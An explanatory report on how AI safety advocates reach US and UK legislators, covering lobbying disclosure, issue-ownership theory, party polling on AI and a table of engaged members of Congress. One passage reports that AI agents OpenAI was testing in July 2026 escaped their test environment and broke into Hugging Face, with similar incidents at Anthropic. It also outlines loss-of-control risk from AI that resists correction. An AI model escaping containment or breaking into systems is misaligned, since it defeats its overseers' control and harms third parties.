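# How AI safety advocates gain access to legislators in different parties

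## What political access is and how it is recorded

AI safety advocates try to persuade governments that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe and that law should reduce the risk. Much of this work takes place in legislatures, chiefly the United States Congress and the UK Parliament. To persuade a legislator, advocates first need access, meaning a chance to make their case to the legislator or the legislator's staff, through anything from an answered email to invited testimony. Influence is a change in a legislator's actions that would not have happened without the advocate. Party affects both access and influence, because the majority decides most of what a legislature debates and most bills in the US Senate need some votes from the minority.

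### From a first reply to a bill

Access tends to build up in steps. An advocate writes to an office, gets a reply, and then meets with a staffer, an employee of a legislator or committee who often decides which outsiders the legislator hears. If the staffer thinks the subject is useful, the advocate may then meet the legislator. A committee may later invite the advocate, or an expert the advocate suggested, to testify at a public hearing. The remaining steps require the legislator to act, first by signing a public statement and then by sponsoring a bill or an amendment.

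Later stages of access require more commitment from the legislator. A half-hour meeting with a staffer takes little time and stays private, whereas a signature ties the politician's name to a contested claim that opponents can quote. The order of the stages can vary. A constituent may reach a member directly, and some legislators have drafted a bill before any advocate calls.

One campaign shows the difference between access and influence. ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies in both countries, approached UK lawmakers without prior contact, briefed those who agreed to meet and asked them for public support. By March 2026, according to its founder Andrea Miotti (posting as Andrea, 2026), one supporter had submitted a cybersecurity bill amendment that described superintelligent AI as a threat to national security. ControlAI gained access when it briefed that legislator, but the amendment counts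 as influence only if the legislator would not have submitted it, or anything like it, without ControlAI.

### The risk and the groups that raise it

These meetings are about catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, loss of human control or comparable harm, up to human extinction. Advocates usually describe two routes to it. People could use a capable model to build a biological weapon or attack infrastructure, or developers could lose control of a system that pursues goals they did not intend and resists correction. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers today's methods of training and controlling AI likely insufficient for future systems, and sees signs in small-scale experiments that advanced AI could act against its intended objectives. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.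 ControlAI's *About Us* argues that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than people, so anyone who built it would put the species at risk. Researchers disagree widely about how likely such outcomes are.

The groups that make this case to legislators want quite different laws. The table runs roughly from disclosure and safety rules for frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) to a ban on superintelligence.

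| Group | Country | Legal form | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | US | Nonprofit, 501(c)(4) | Transparency and safety rules for AI developers |
| Encode | US | Nonprofit | State and federal safety laws, such as California's transparency law SB 53 |
| Alliance for Secure AI | US | Nonprofit | Federal and state AI safety legislation |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | US | Nonprofit, 501(c)(4) | Safety duties for developers of frontier models |
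| PauseAI | Founded in the Netherlands, with groups elsewhere | Nonprofit with volunteer chapters | An international pause on training the most powerful systems |
| Future of Life Institute | US | Nonprofit, 501(c)(3) | No superintelligence without scientific consensus on safety and public support |
| ControlAI | UK and US | UK company limited by guarantee; US 501(c)(4) | A global prohibition on developing superintelligence |

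The codes refer to sections of US tax law. A 501(c)(3) is a charity, which may devote only a limited part of its work to lobbying. A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" organisation, which may lobby without that limit, but its donors cannot claim a charitable tax deduction.

A group's demands and legal form do not determine how it presents itself to the parties. In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, Knapp (2026) describes his employer, the Alliance for Secure AI, as bipartisan, and urges Congress not to let the dispute over preemption (federal law overriding state laws) prevent a federal framework. ControlAI calls its American work strictly non-partisan, while asking for far more than the Alliance does. It also declines to back measures that it believes do nothing about the extinction risk from AI, and gives moratoriums on data centres and deregulation of AI development as examples.

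The groups' funding is harder to trace than their demands, because US law does not generally require nonprofits of either kind to publish their donors' names. Much of the Future of Life Institute's endowment came from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. ControlAI's entry in the lobbying register of the German parliament, the Bundestag (2026), gives a Washington address and lists one donor for February to December 2025, Secure Future Research, which gave between €110,001 and €120,000 for general purposes. Total donations for the period fall in the same range. The entry does not identify the funders of the British company.

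### Who can open the door

In Congress, advocates usually start with a member's personal office, where a legislative assistant covers technology alongside several other subjects. Any of the 535 voting members can introduce a bill or co-sponsor a colleague's, so even a junior member of the minority is worth meeting. Fewer people control whether a bill advances. A committee's chair, who always comes from the majority party, largely decides which hearings the committee holds and which bills it votes on. The ranking member, the committee's most senior member from the minority, has separate staff and usually chooses a smaller share of the witnesses, so an advocate whom the chair's staff ignore can still get to testify through the other party. The Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader decide most of what comes to a floor vote.

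Westminster distributes these powers differently. The government sits in Parliament and controls most of the time in the House of Commons, so backbenchers (MPs who hold no ministerial or opposition frontbench post) rarely get a bill passed into law without ministers' help. The opposition has more influence on select committees, which examine policy and question witnesses, because the parties divide the chairs roughly in proportion to their seats and MPs elect most of the chairs. These committees also publish calls for written evidence, which anyone may answer without a prior relationship.

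Peers, the unelected members of the House of Lords, have no constituencies and often little or no staff, which makes them easier to reach in person. Many belong to no party. Any peer can table an amendment to a bill and have it debated, but in the Commons the Speaker or a committee chair selects which amendments are debated. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures can sign statements and press their own governments, but they cannot amend a bill at Westminster. A count of "UK lawmakers" may therefore combine people with very different powers over AI law.

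### What the public record shows

American lobbying law treats a conversation with a junior staffer much as it treats one with a senator. Under the US House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), covered officials include members and the employees of members, committees, party leaders and caucuses. A person counts as a lobbyist if they make more than one paid contact with such officials for a client and, over any three-month period, spend at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying. An organisation with its own lobbyists must register once its quarterly lobbying expenses exceed $16,000, and an outside firm must register once its quarterly income from a client exceeds $3,500. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an annual audit by Congress's investigative arm, gives the same thresholds.

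The quarterly report that follows lists the client, the lobbyists' names, income or expenses, the subjects and bill numbers, and the chambers and agencies contacted, but not the members or staffers met. An advocate who met fifty Republicans could therefore file the same report as one who met fifty Democrats. The chambers listed also distinguish few filers, since GAO estimated that 86% of reports listed the House and 83% the Senate.

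These filings leave out several kinds of access. A request for a meeting is not a lobbying contact unless it includes an attempt to influence the official. The statute, in the text published by GovInfo, excludes unpaid volunteers from its definition of an employee, which matters for a movement that sends citizens to meet their representatives. Someone who meets dozens of members but spends less than a fifth of her working time on lobbying is not named, although a registered employer must include the cost of her lobbying in its total.

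Reported lobbying totals are approximate, and two groups' totals may cover different activities. Filers round amounts of $5,000 or more to the nearest $10,000, so a firm with $5,700 in income reports $10,000. Nonprofits may also use definitions from tax law instead of those in the lobbying act, and those that do must include what they spent on state lobbying and on appeals to the public.

GAO reviewed a sample of 101 quarterly reports and estimated that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94% of reports. Of the reports that listed contact with the House, 82% had documents to confirm it. Lobbyists are not required to keep these documents, so a missing one does not prove that an entry is false. The law does not require GAO to look for groups that failed to register or to check whether reports left out any lobbying. A separate twice-yearly filing does name politicians, but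 it covers political contributions, not conversations.

British government departments publish the meetings of ministers and senior officials every quarter, including calls that take the place of a meeting, as the government confirmed in a written answer of March 2026 reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). The entries name both the outside organisation and the minister, which American reports do not, but they give little detail. Transparency International UK's *Lobbying, Disclosure and Access to Government* (2026) found that the stated purpose of a meeting averaged 11 words in the second half of 2025, against 118 words for entries in Scotland's lobbying register. Local Government Lawyer lists further defects, including that files are scattered over 24 locations each quarter and that some meetings are missing even though other sources show they took place.

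The UK also has a register of lobbyists, but it covers only consultants who lobby for clients, so a campaign group whose own employees do its lobbying does not have to join. Transparency International UK estimated from 2020 records that the register included at most 4% of the lobbyists who appeared in the meetings data, but it calls this figure inconclusive because the two datasets are hard to match.

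The UK Parliament does not require most of the legislators whom AI safety advocates meet to record their meetings. Siân Berry MP's *Trust in politics matters* (2026) notes that MPs must declare substantial gifts and hospitality but need not publish their meetings with lobbyists. Berry, a Green, publishes hers voluntarily and listed more than 40 policy meetings between 5 October 2025 and 4 January 2026. Scotland's register, by contrast, covers paid lobbyists' face-to-face conversations with members of the Scottish Parliament.

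Reforms discussed at Westminster through 2026 did not close this gap. In July the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a standards watchdog, proposed publishing details of government meetings monthly and creating a register of all lobbyists, including in-house staff and charities. Spotlight on Corruption's *The lobbying review* (2026) welcomed the plan and said Parliament should go further on matters including the lobbying of parliamentarians. On 24 November, the day before a scheduled Commons debate on lobbying transparency, Geoghegan's *We know how to fix Westminster sleaze. Why is my government waiting?* (2026) described much of Labour's promised clean-up of politics as unfinished.

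In 2023 the European Parliament voted by 505 to 93, with 52 abstentions, for changes that require all members to publish their meetings with interest groups and with representatives of non-EU countries. The changes are set out in its *Parliament strengthens rules on integrity, transparency and accountability*, and the requirement was still in force at the end of 2025. Transparency International EU counted over 30,000 published meetings in roughly the first year after the 2024 election, 314% more than in a similar period of the previous term. It attributed most of the increase to the new rule, which also covers members' assistants. The European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament’s Rules of Procedure concerning the declaration of input* (2025) also requires a rapporteur, the member who drafts a report on a proposal, to list the interest groups and foreign authorities that supplied input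 on it.

### Counting meetings by party

Researchers cannot work out from these disclosures how many Republicans and how many Democrats an AI safety group has met. The published British data cover meetings with ministers, who come from the governing party, so a tally would show almost only Labour politicians, even if the group had also met many Conservatives, Liberal Democrats or crossbench peers. Adding voluntary logs such as Berry's would skew the count towards members who favour disclosure. A researcher could build a reasonable count by political group only for the European Parliament, and its accuracy would depend on how fully members comply.

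Figures for Congress and Westminster therefore come mostly from the advocates, who choose their own units. ControlAI reports over 100 briefings for "members of Congress and staff" without separating the two groups. Andrea counts "lawmakers" for the campaign as a whole and "offices" for the United States. An office visited three times might be counted once or three times in such a tally.

The later steps leave better evidence, since witness lists, public signatures and bill sponsorships all include names that anyone can use to identify a party. But these records show only the legislators who agreed to something in public. If twenty members of one party and ten of another sign a statement, the first party may be more receptive, or the advocates may have met more of its members. A reader can't tell which without knowing how many legislators in each party the advocates approached and how many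 they met, and neither Congress nor Westminster requires anyone to publish those numbers.

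## Whether either party owns the issue of AI safety

A party owns an issue when the public has believed for years that the party cares more about the issue and handles it better than the other party does. In the United States, Republicans own taxes and Democrats own health care. Ownership affects access because a legislator who takes up the other party's issue may draw voters' attention to something that helps opponents. Neither party owned AI safety in 2026. Voters split almost evenly on which party to trust with AI, and many trusted neither. But Democratic and Republican voters were diverging in how much they worried about AI, and Democrats had begun to campaign on parts of the subject.

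### Where ownership comes from

Political scientists first used the idea of issue ownership to explain election campaigns. Petrocik (1996), in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case Study*, argued that candidates stress the problems their party has a reputation for solving, so that voters choose with those problems in mind. He compared news coverage, voters' own lists of important problems, and votes in presidential elections from 1960 to 1992. He found that candidates did stress different problems, and that voters' concerns influenced their choices even after accounting for the standard predictors of the vote.

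In *Partisan Priorities* (2013), Egan collected thousands of survey questions on which party could better handle an issue and tested three explanations for how a party comes to own one. The evidence supported the explanation that voters notice which party makes the issue a priority, since parties in power passed major laws and spent federal money on the issues they owned. It did not support the explanations that voters prefer the owning party's policies or have seen it perform better in office. Voters did not especially like the parties' policies on the issues they owned, and national conditions on those issues did not detectably improve when the owner governed. The parties mostly owned the same issues in the 2010s as in the 1970s.

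Activists help keep an issue a top priority for a party. Howard Jarvis, who led the campaign for California's 1978 limit on property taxes, had worked with the state's Republicans for about a decade. Labour unions pressed Democrats to expand health coverage, but they also helped defeat a national insurance plan in the mid-1970s because it would not have covered everyone. Egan found that lawmakers respond less to shifts in public opinion on the issues their party owns, because activists are especially rigid on them.

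Egan's theory applies to "consensus issues", where most people share the goal, such as clean air or safe streets. It does not apply well to abortion or guns, where any position attracts some voters and repels others. AI safety looks like a consensus issue. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a September poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in which about eight in ten adults said the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority, with similar shares in both parties. On Egan's account, such agreement does not prevent one party from owning an issue, because voters of both parties also want better health care and a cleaner environment, and Democrats own both issues. Advocates nonetheless often cite the agreement as a sign that AI safety can stay bipartisan.

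### How an issue becomes partisan

Issue ownership describes a reputation that a party already has. *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution* (Carmines and Stimson, 1986) uses the case of racial desegregation to explain how a new division between the parties forms. In its model, party leaders first take different positions. Voters then notice the difference, and those who care about the issue come to like one party more and the other less. Finally, people's party loyalties line up with their views on the issue, partly because young voters with new loyalties replace older ones.

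Votes in Congress from 1945 to 1980 show the parties trading positions on desegregation. Republicans began as the more liberal party, while southerners dominated the Democrats. The parties' positions started to shift after the 1958 elections and had reversed by the end of the period. The public took longer to notice. When asked in 1960 which party was more likely to secure fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing, 22.7% of respondents chose Democrats, 21.3% chose Republicans and 55.9% saw no difference. Around 1964 voters began to tell the parties apart, and racial liberals and conservatives, who had liked the two parties about equally, began to favour different ones.

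Most issues never complete this sequence. Carmines and Stimson thought that voters often divide briefly over something new and then lose interest. In their later book, *Issue evolution* (1989), they also examined party activists, who matter most to an advocacy group. As activists on an issue concentrate in one party, groups that work on it find their volunteers, donors and friendly staffers there too. The other party's legislators may then treat these groups as opponents, even if the groups are formally non-partisan.

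### What this predicts for access

None of these studies measured who gets meetings, so any prediction about access is an inference from them. If one party owned AI safety, advocates should find it easy to get meetings with its legislators, who would have staff assigned to the subject and activists who reward them for working on it. The same activists could insist on terms, as the unions did over health insurance. In the other party, a hearing would publicise an issue that helps opponents, so members would have reason to decline or to discuss only narrow parts of it. Advocates' access would also rise and fall as elections changed which party controlled the committees.

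If neither party owned the issue, a legislator in either could take a meeting with little political risk. But party leaders would gain little reputation from passing a law, so they would have less reason to give one floor time. Advocates should then see many first meetings, sponsors from both parties on the same bills, and few bills that reach a vote.

Climate policy shows how these patterns can change. Egan lists the environment among the issues that Democrats own, and *Trust the Party Line* (Holian 2006), a study of presidents from Reagan to Clinton, treats environmental protection as a party-owned issue. Yet in 2008 both parties' presidential nominees supported a cap on greenhouse gas emissions with tradable permits. The House passed such a bill in June 2009 by 219 to 212, with eight Republican votes. The Inflation Reduction Act, which contained the largest climate spending in American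 history, passed in 2022 with no Republican votes.

Democrats had owned the environment as an issue for decades before Republican support for emissions limits collapsed, so ownership alone cannot explain the change. Republican leaders also had to change their positions, which is the first step in Carmines and Stimson's model. Even after that, both parties supported the Energy Act of 2020, which authorised research on nuclear power and carbon capture. Climate advocates could still approach Republican offices about energy technology, but had much less hope of winning their votes for emissions limits. If AI followed the same course, AI safety advocates might still get meetings with Republicans about cyberattacks or Chinese espionage, but no longer about binding limits on American developers.

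### Which party voters trust on AI

Researchers usually measure ownership by asking which party would handle an issue better, and at least four national polls asked this about AI in 2026. The polls came from NBC News, reported in Newsmax's *Poll* (2026); Fox News, reported in its own *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*; the New York Times and Siena College, reported in the Chinese-language World Journal's *紐時民調：選民對處理AI議題信任度 共和黨領先民主黨*; and AP-NORC.

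| Pollster | Date in 2026 | Sample | Democrats | Republicans | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | 27 February to 3 March | 1,000 registered voters | 19% | 20% | 33% |
| Fox News | 17 to 20 April | 1,001 registered voters | 51% | 46% | Not reported |
| New York Times/Siena | Published 15 September | Voters | 40% | 42% | Not reported |
| AP-NORC | 24 to 28 September | 2,140 adults | 23% | 21% | 39% |

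The gap between the parties never exceeds five points, whereas Democrats have usually led on health care by double digits. The question's format changed the results far more than the date did. In the Fox News poll, 97% of voters picked a party, which suggests the question did not offer "neither". When pollsters did offer it, more respondents chose "neither" than chose either party. Another 24% of NBC's respondents said the parties were about the same. Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster whose firm helped run the NBC survey, called the issue "up for grabs".

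Headlines from September 2026 could mislead a reader about which party led on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, described the Times/Siena result as a small Republican lead, though the lead was within the margin of error. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found a small Democratic lead in early October, with many people unsure or trusting neither party.

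AI was the only issue in the Times/Siena poll on which Republicans led. Democrats led by seven points on both the economy and immigration and by ten on the deficit, so their general popularity that autumn did not extend to AI. Views on AI varied widely by age, with Republicans leading by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 but trailing by 32 among those under 30.

Only about half of the people who identify with each party thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, according to the Associated Press's account of the AP-NORC survey, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Roughly three in ten in each party said neither party was.

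AP-NORC's 23% and 21% are close to the 1960 figures on race, although the older question was about what the parties would do and the newer one is about whom people trust. An even split may not last, since most of the public could tell the parties apart on race within about four years.

### How concerned each party's voters are

Polls on AI itself show that a majority favors caution and that the difference between the parties is growing. AP-NORC asked whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. 64% said too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), and 8% said too slowly. An earlier Fox News poll, in December 2025, asked registered voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Balara (2025) reported that eight in ten chose careful development, with majorities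 across the groups surveyed, but that voters disagreed about who should regulate AI.

Pew Research Center has asked the same question for longer, so its surveys are a better guide to change. They ask whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The figures in Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) count independents with the party they lean towards. The table gives the share who were more concerned than excited.

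| Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% |

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats until 2024, but by June 2026 Democrats were more worried. Democrats also became more likely than Republicans to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years. The share of Democrats who expected this rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the share of Republicans went from 70% to 68%.

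These questions measure concern about AI in general. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be thinking of a lost job, a child's chatbot or human extinction. AP-NORC's item on human control comes closest to the risk that safety advocates raise. People who are concerned about AI may also doubt that legislation will help. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), based on a February 2026 survey of adults, found that Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. That may partly reflect who was running the government.

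### Data centres and the exit polls

The midterm elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress, were the first large test of AI as a voting issue. Most of the evidence concerns data centres. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a "major" factor. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, described the question as covering data centres, while The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* described it as covering AI and data centres together. Under either description, the 56% total can't show how many people voted on the dangers of advanced AI.

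Voters in both parties opposed data centres, but voting did not change much with that opposition. The NBC poll found that 76% of voters would oppose a new data centre in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most opponents voted Democratic. Most Republicans also opposed a local data centre, but those who did still voted mostly for Republicans.

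*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed data centres in their communities. Among all opponents, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opposition still correlated with Democratic vote choice after the researchers accounted for partisanship, ideology and demographics, but people who had decided to vote Democratic for other reasons may have adopted the party's line on data centres.

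The party gap also depends on the answer options pollsters offer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) shows that 57% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans opposed new data centres in their area in February and March. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed construction, and 30% did, so its lower totals don't prove that opposition grew by August.

In the August survey, 28% of respondents raised environmental harm in their own words, 15% quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. Data centres could still make AI more of a Democratic issue, because they connect it to the environment. Nazzaro and Frazin quoted the leaders of two environmental groups, Climate Power and the League of Conservation Voters, who presented the results as a victory for their side. An AI safety group that joined such a campaign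 would gain allies with strong ties to Democrats, but it might hurt its standing in Republican offices. ControlAI's refusal to support data-centre moratoriums keeps it out of that coalition.

### Divisions inside each party

Voters learn a party's position from its leaders, and in 2026 leaders in both parties disagreed with their own colleagues. President Trump called the alarm over AI a "hoax" in September and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would surrender America's lead to China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Both men objected more to binding rules than to oversight in general. Later in September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with leading companies that provides for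 internal and external auditors to assess safety.

The Republicans who wanted more came largely from the party's populist wing, which distrusts large technology companies. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri proposed a federal programme to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported that Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida had called for a special session of Congress on AI, which Johnson opposed. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, appeared at the same "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington as Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent senator from Vermont.

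Other Republicans stood between these positions. John Thune, who controlled the Senate floor as majority leader, was working on an AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but argued that industry should write the first rules. An advocate who assumed that every Republican shared the president's view would have missed several offices interested in the subject, including Thune's.

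Democrats disagreed mainly about how far to go. Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a bill that would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending proposals by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes this bill alongside more limited Democratic plans. Senator Mark Warner wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead the testing of models, and Senator Maria Cantwell wanted developers to report serious safety incidents promptly. Representative Ted Lieu's bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down.

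Preemption divided Democrats too. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts worked with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, on a frontier AI bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries cited her work as an example of what his party was doing on AI, although the override made the bill unpopular with some Democrats and some safety advocates. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that in the Senate, Democrats and safety groups feared that talks in the Commerce Committee would let the industry police itself.

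This is roughly what the theory predicts for an issue that neither party owns. Lieu, Hawley, Trahan and Thune all had a partner from the other party, and none of their bills was close to passing in September. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because sponsors who need minority votes in the Senate seek partners from the other party on many subjects, including some that one party owns. Leaders also have reasons for inaction besides a lack of ownership, including the president's opposition to regulation and the division of the subject among many committees.

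### Whether leaders could still move opinion

Agreement between the parties' voters may be shallow. People can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without having thought about it much, then adopt their party's position once its leaders make it clear. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters that began the day after the president's post about guardrails, provides some evidence for this worry. Among Republicans, 73% put safety ahead of innovation, but 40% approved of Trump's AI policy, 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure. Many of them had apparently not connected their preference with the president's record, so a clearer message from him could still change their views.

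Pew's trends also fit the idea that voters follow their party's leaders. Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while it hardly changed among moderates in both parties. The most liberal and conservative people tend to follow politics closely and hear their leaders first. Pew did not test whether leaders caused the shift, and the Republican decline began before Trump returned to office in January 2025. General feelings about AI also seem to change easily. Navigator Research found 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable views in September, and 46% favourable and 45% unfavourable a month later.

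Other results show limits to leaders' influence on voters. AP-NORC began interviewing ten days after Trump's post, and a majority of Republicans still said AI was developing too fast. Data centres are a harder test, because Trump had promoted them openly for months. Most Republicans opposed having one nearby anyway, and some Republican politicians changed their positions to match. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had promised to make his state the centre of AI development, announced a halt to new permits. These politicians followed their voters, which is the reverse of the order in Carmines and Stimson's account.

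People can see a data centre and its effect on their electricity bill, but loss of control over AI remains abstract to most of them. Leaders can therefore probably change Republican opinion on catastrophic risk more easily than opinion on data centres. An advocate can accurately tell a Republican office that many of its voters want more caution, but the staffer can reply, just as accurately, that most Republicans who disliked data centres still voted for the party.

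### Whether Democrats began to claim the issue

Democratic leaders spoke about AI more often and more urgently from September 2026. Senate leader Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing on frontier AI and said Congress must act if Trump did not. Jeffries promised to make AI a priority. After the election, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that the party intended to use its new majorities to set guardrails, in contrast to Republicans' focus on innovation. Egan's work gives these promises some weight, since parties build ownership of an issue by putting it first when they govern.

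But the party had only announced a priority, and on 4 December it still had no clear consensus on what a law should contain. Some Republicans had joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI development, which made it harder for voters to see a difference between the parties. Apart from Rasmussen's, the September and October polls gave Democrats small leads at most, and all of them were taken before the election.

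Democrats may also have gained from discontent with the president without building their own reputation on AI. AP-NORC found that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, yet only 23% trusted Democrats more. *Issue Ownership and Presidential Campaigning, 1952-2000* (Petrocik, 2003) distinguished owned issues from "performance issues" such as the state of the economy, on which either party can benefit temporarily by blaming the other for bad results. If AI is a performance issue, the Democratic advantage could disappear once Democrats share responsibility for the results.

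The new Congress could make AI safety more bipartisan or more partisan. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in March, which would keep Republicans involved. A party-line fight over guardrails, followed by a presidential veto, would show voters a clear difference between the parties and give Republican offices that now meet with AI safety advocates a reason to stop.

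## Which members of Congress engage with catastrophic risk

Congress does not publish records of its members' meetings, so evidence of which members engage with catastrophic risk has to come from public actions, such as signing letters, sponsoring bills and joining groups. Members of both parties took such actions in 2026, but far more Democrats did than Republicans. About half of House Democrats signed a letter about catastrophic risk in September. At least eleven House Republicans signed a more moderate letter, joined a new caucus on AI safety or called for a special session on AI.

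### The 2024 framework

Four senators published a proposal on extreme AI risks in April 2024, more than two years before most of their colleagues took up the subject. They were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and Angus King of Maine, an independent who sits with the Democrats. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes their central warning that some risks from AI "could have catastrophic effects", and that advanced systems might one day help people develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

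That passage deals with misuse by terrorists and foreign adversaries and does not mention AI escaping human control. This focus fit the senators' other work, since Reed chaired the Armed Services Committee and both King and Moran sat on the Intelligence Committee. They could treat AI as another weapons problem, which the parties were already used to working on together.

Other members went further that year. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress must not ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance that AI would end humanity. Two Democratic and two Republican senators, including Chuck Schumer, asked committees to assess the risks of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Wasil and Durgin selected statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their paper can't show how common such views were in Congress. Romney retired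 in January 2025, and most of the members who led on the subject in 2026 were different.

### Who acted in 2026

Two events led many more members to engage with catastrophic risk. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic, a rival developer, then disclosed similar incidents. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone within the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members, most of them Democrats, called for action within days.

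The table lists the four senators of 2024, followed by fifteen members who were prominent in 2026. Most of the September acts come from Solender and from Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, which reproduces a Wall Street Journal report. The table lists only some of the committees each member sat on at the time.

| Member | Party and state | Committees | Background | Public act |
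|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitt Romney | Republican, Utah | Foreign Relations; Homeland Security | Former governor | 2024 framework |
| Jack Reed | Democrat, Rhode Island | Armed Services (chair in 2024) | Former Army officer | 2024 framework |
| Jerry Moran | Republican, Kansas | Commerce; Intelligence | Lawyer | 2024 framework |
| Angus King | Independent, Maine | Armed Services; Intelligence | Co-chaired a national commission on cyber defence | 2024 framework |
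| Josh Hawley | Republican, Missouri | Homeland Security (subcommittee chair); Judiciary | Former state attorney general | Investigated OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack; sought a vote on an AI testing bill |
| Richard Blumenthal | Democrat, Connecticut | Homeland Security; Judiciary | Former state attorney general | Sponsored the testing bill with Hawley; questioned OpenAI |
| Ted Cruz | Republican, Texas | Commerce (chair) | Former state solicitor general | Called AI's dangers "scary stuff"; hoped to advance Klobuchar's bill |
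| Amy Klobuchar | Democrat, Minnesota | Commerce; Judiciary | Former prosecutor | Worked on a bill about nuclear and biological threats from AI |
| Bernie Sanders | Independent, Vermont | Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (ranking member) | Long-standing critic of large corporations | Proposed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence |
| Ted Lieu | Democrat, California | Judiciary | Computer science degree | Sponsored a shutdown bill; signed the Beyer and Liccardo letters |
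| Nathaniel Moran | Republican, Texas | Ways and Means | Lawyer | Sponsored the shutdown bill with Lieu; co-chairs the safety caucus |
| Jay Obernolte | Republican, California | Energy and Commerce; Science | Master's in AI; founded a video game company | Sponsored a frontier AI bill; signed the Beyer letter |
| Lori Trahan | Democrat, Massachusetts | Energy and Commerce | Former technology executive | Sponsored the frontier AI bill with Obernolte; signed both letters |
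| Don Beyer | Democrat, Virginia | Ways and Means | Part-time master's study in machine learning | Led a letter to House leaders; co-chairs the safety caucus |
| George Whitesides | Democrat, California | Armed Services; Science | Former chief executive of Virgin Galactic | Co-led the Liccardo letter; co-chairs the safety caucus |
| Sara Jacobs | Democrat, California | Armed Services; Foreign Affairs | Former foreign policy adviser | Signed the Beyer letter; published an AI proposal with Maloy and Beyer |
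| Celeste Maloy | Republican, Utah | Appropriations; Natural Resources | Lawyer and former congressional aide | Published the proposal with Jacobs and Beyer; joined the safety caucus |
| Bill Foster | Democrat, Illinois | Financial Services | Particle physicist | Discussed a House select committee on AI with party leaders |
| Anna Paulina Luna | Republican, Florida | Oversight; Foreign Affairs | Air Force veteran | Called for a special session of Congress on AI |

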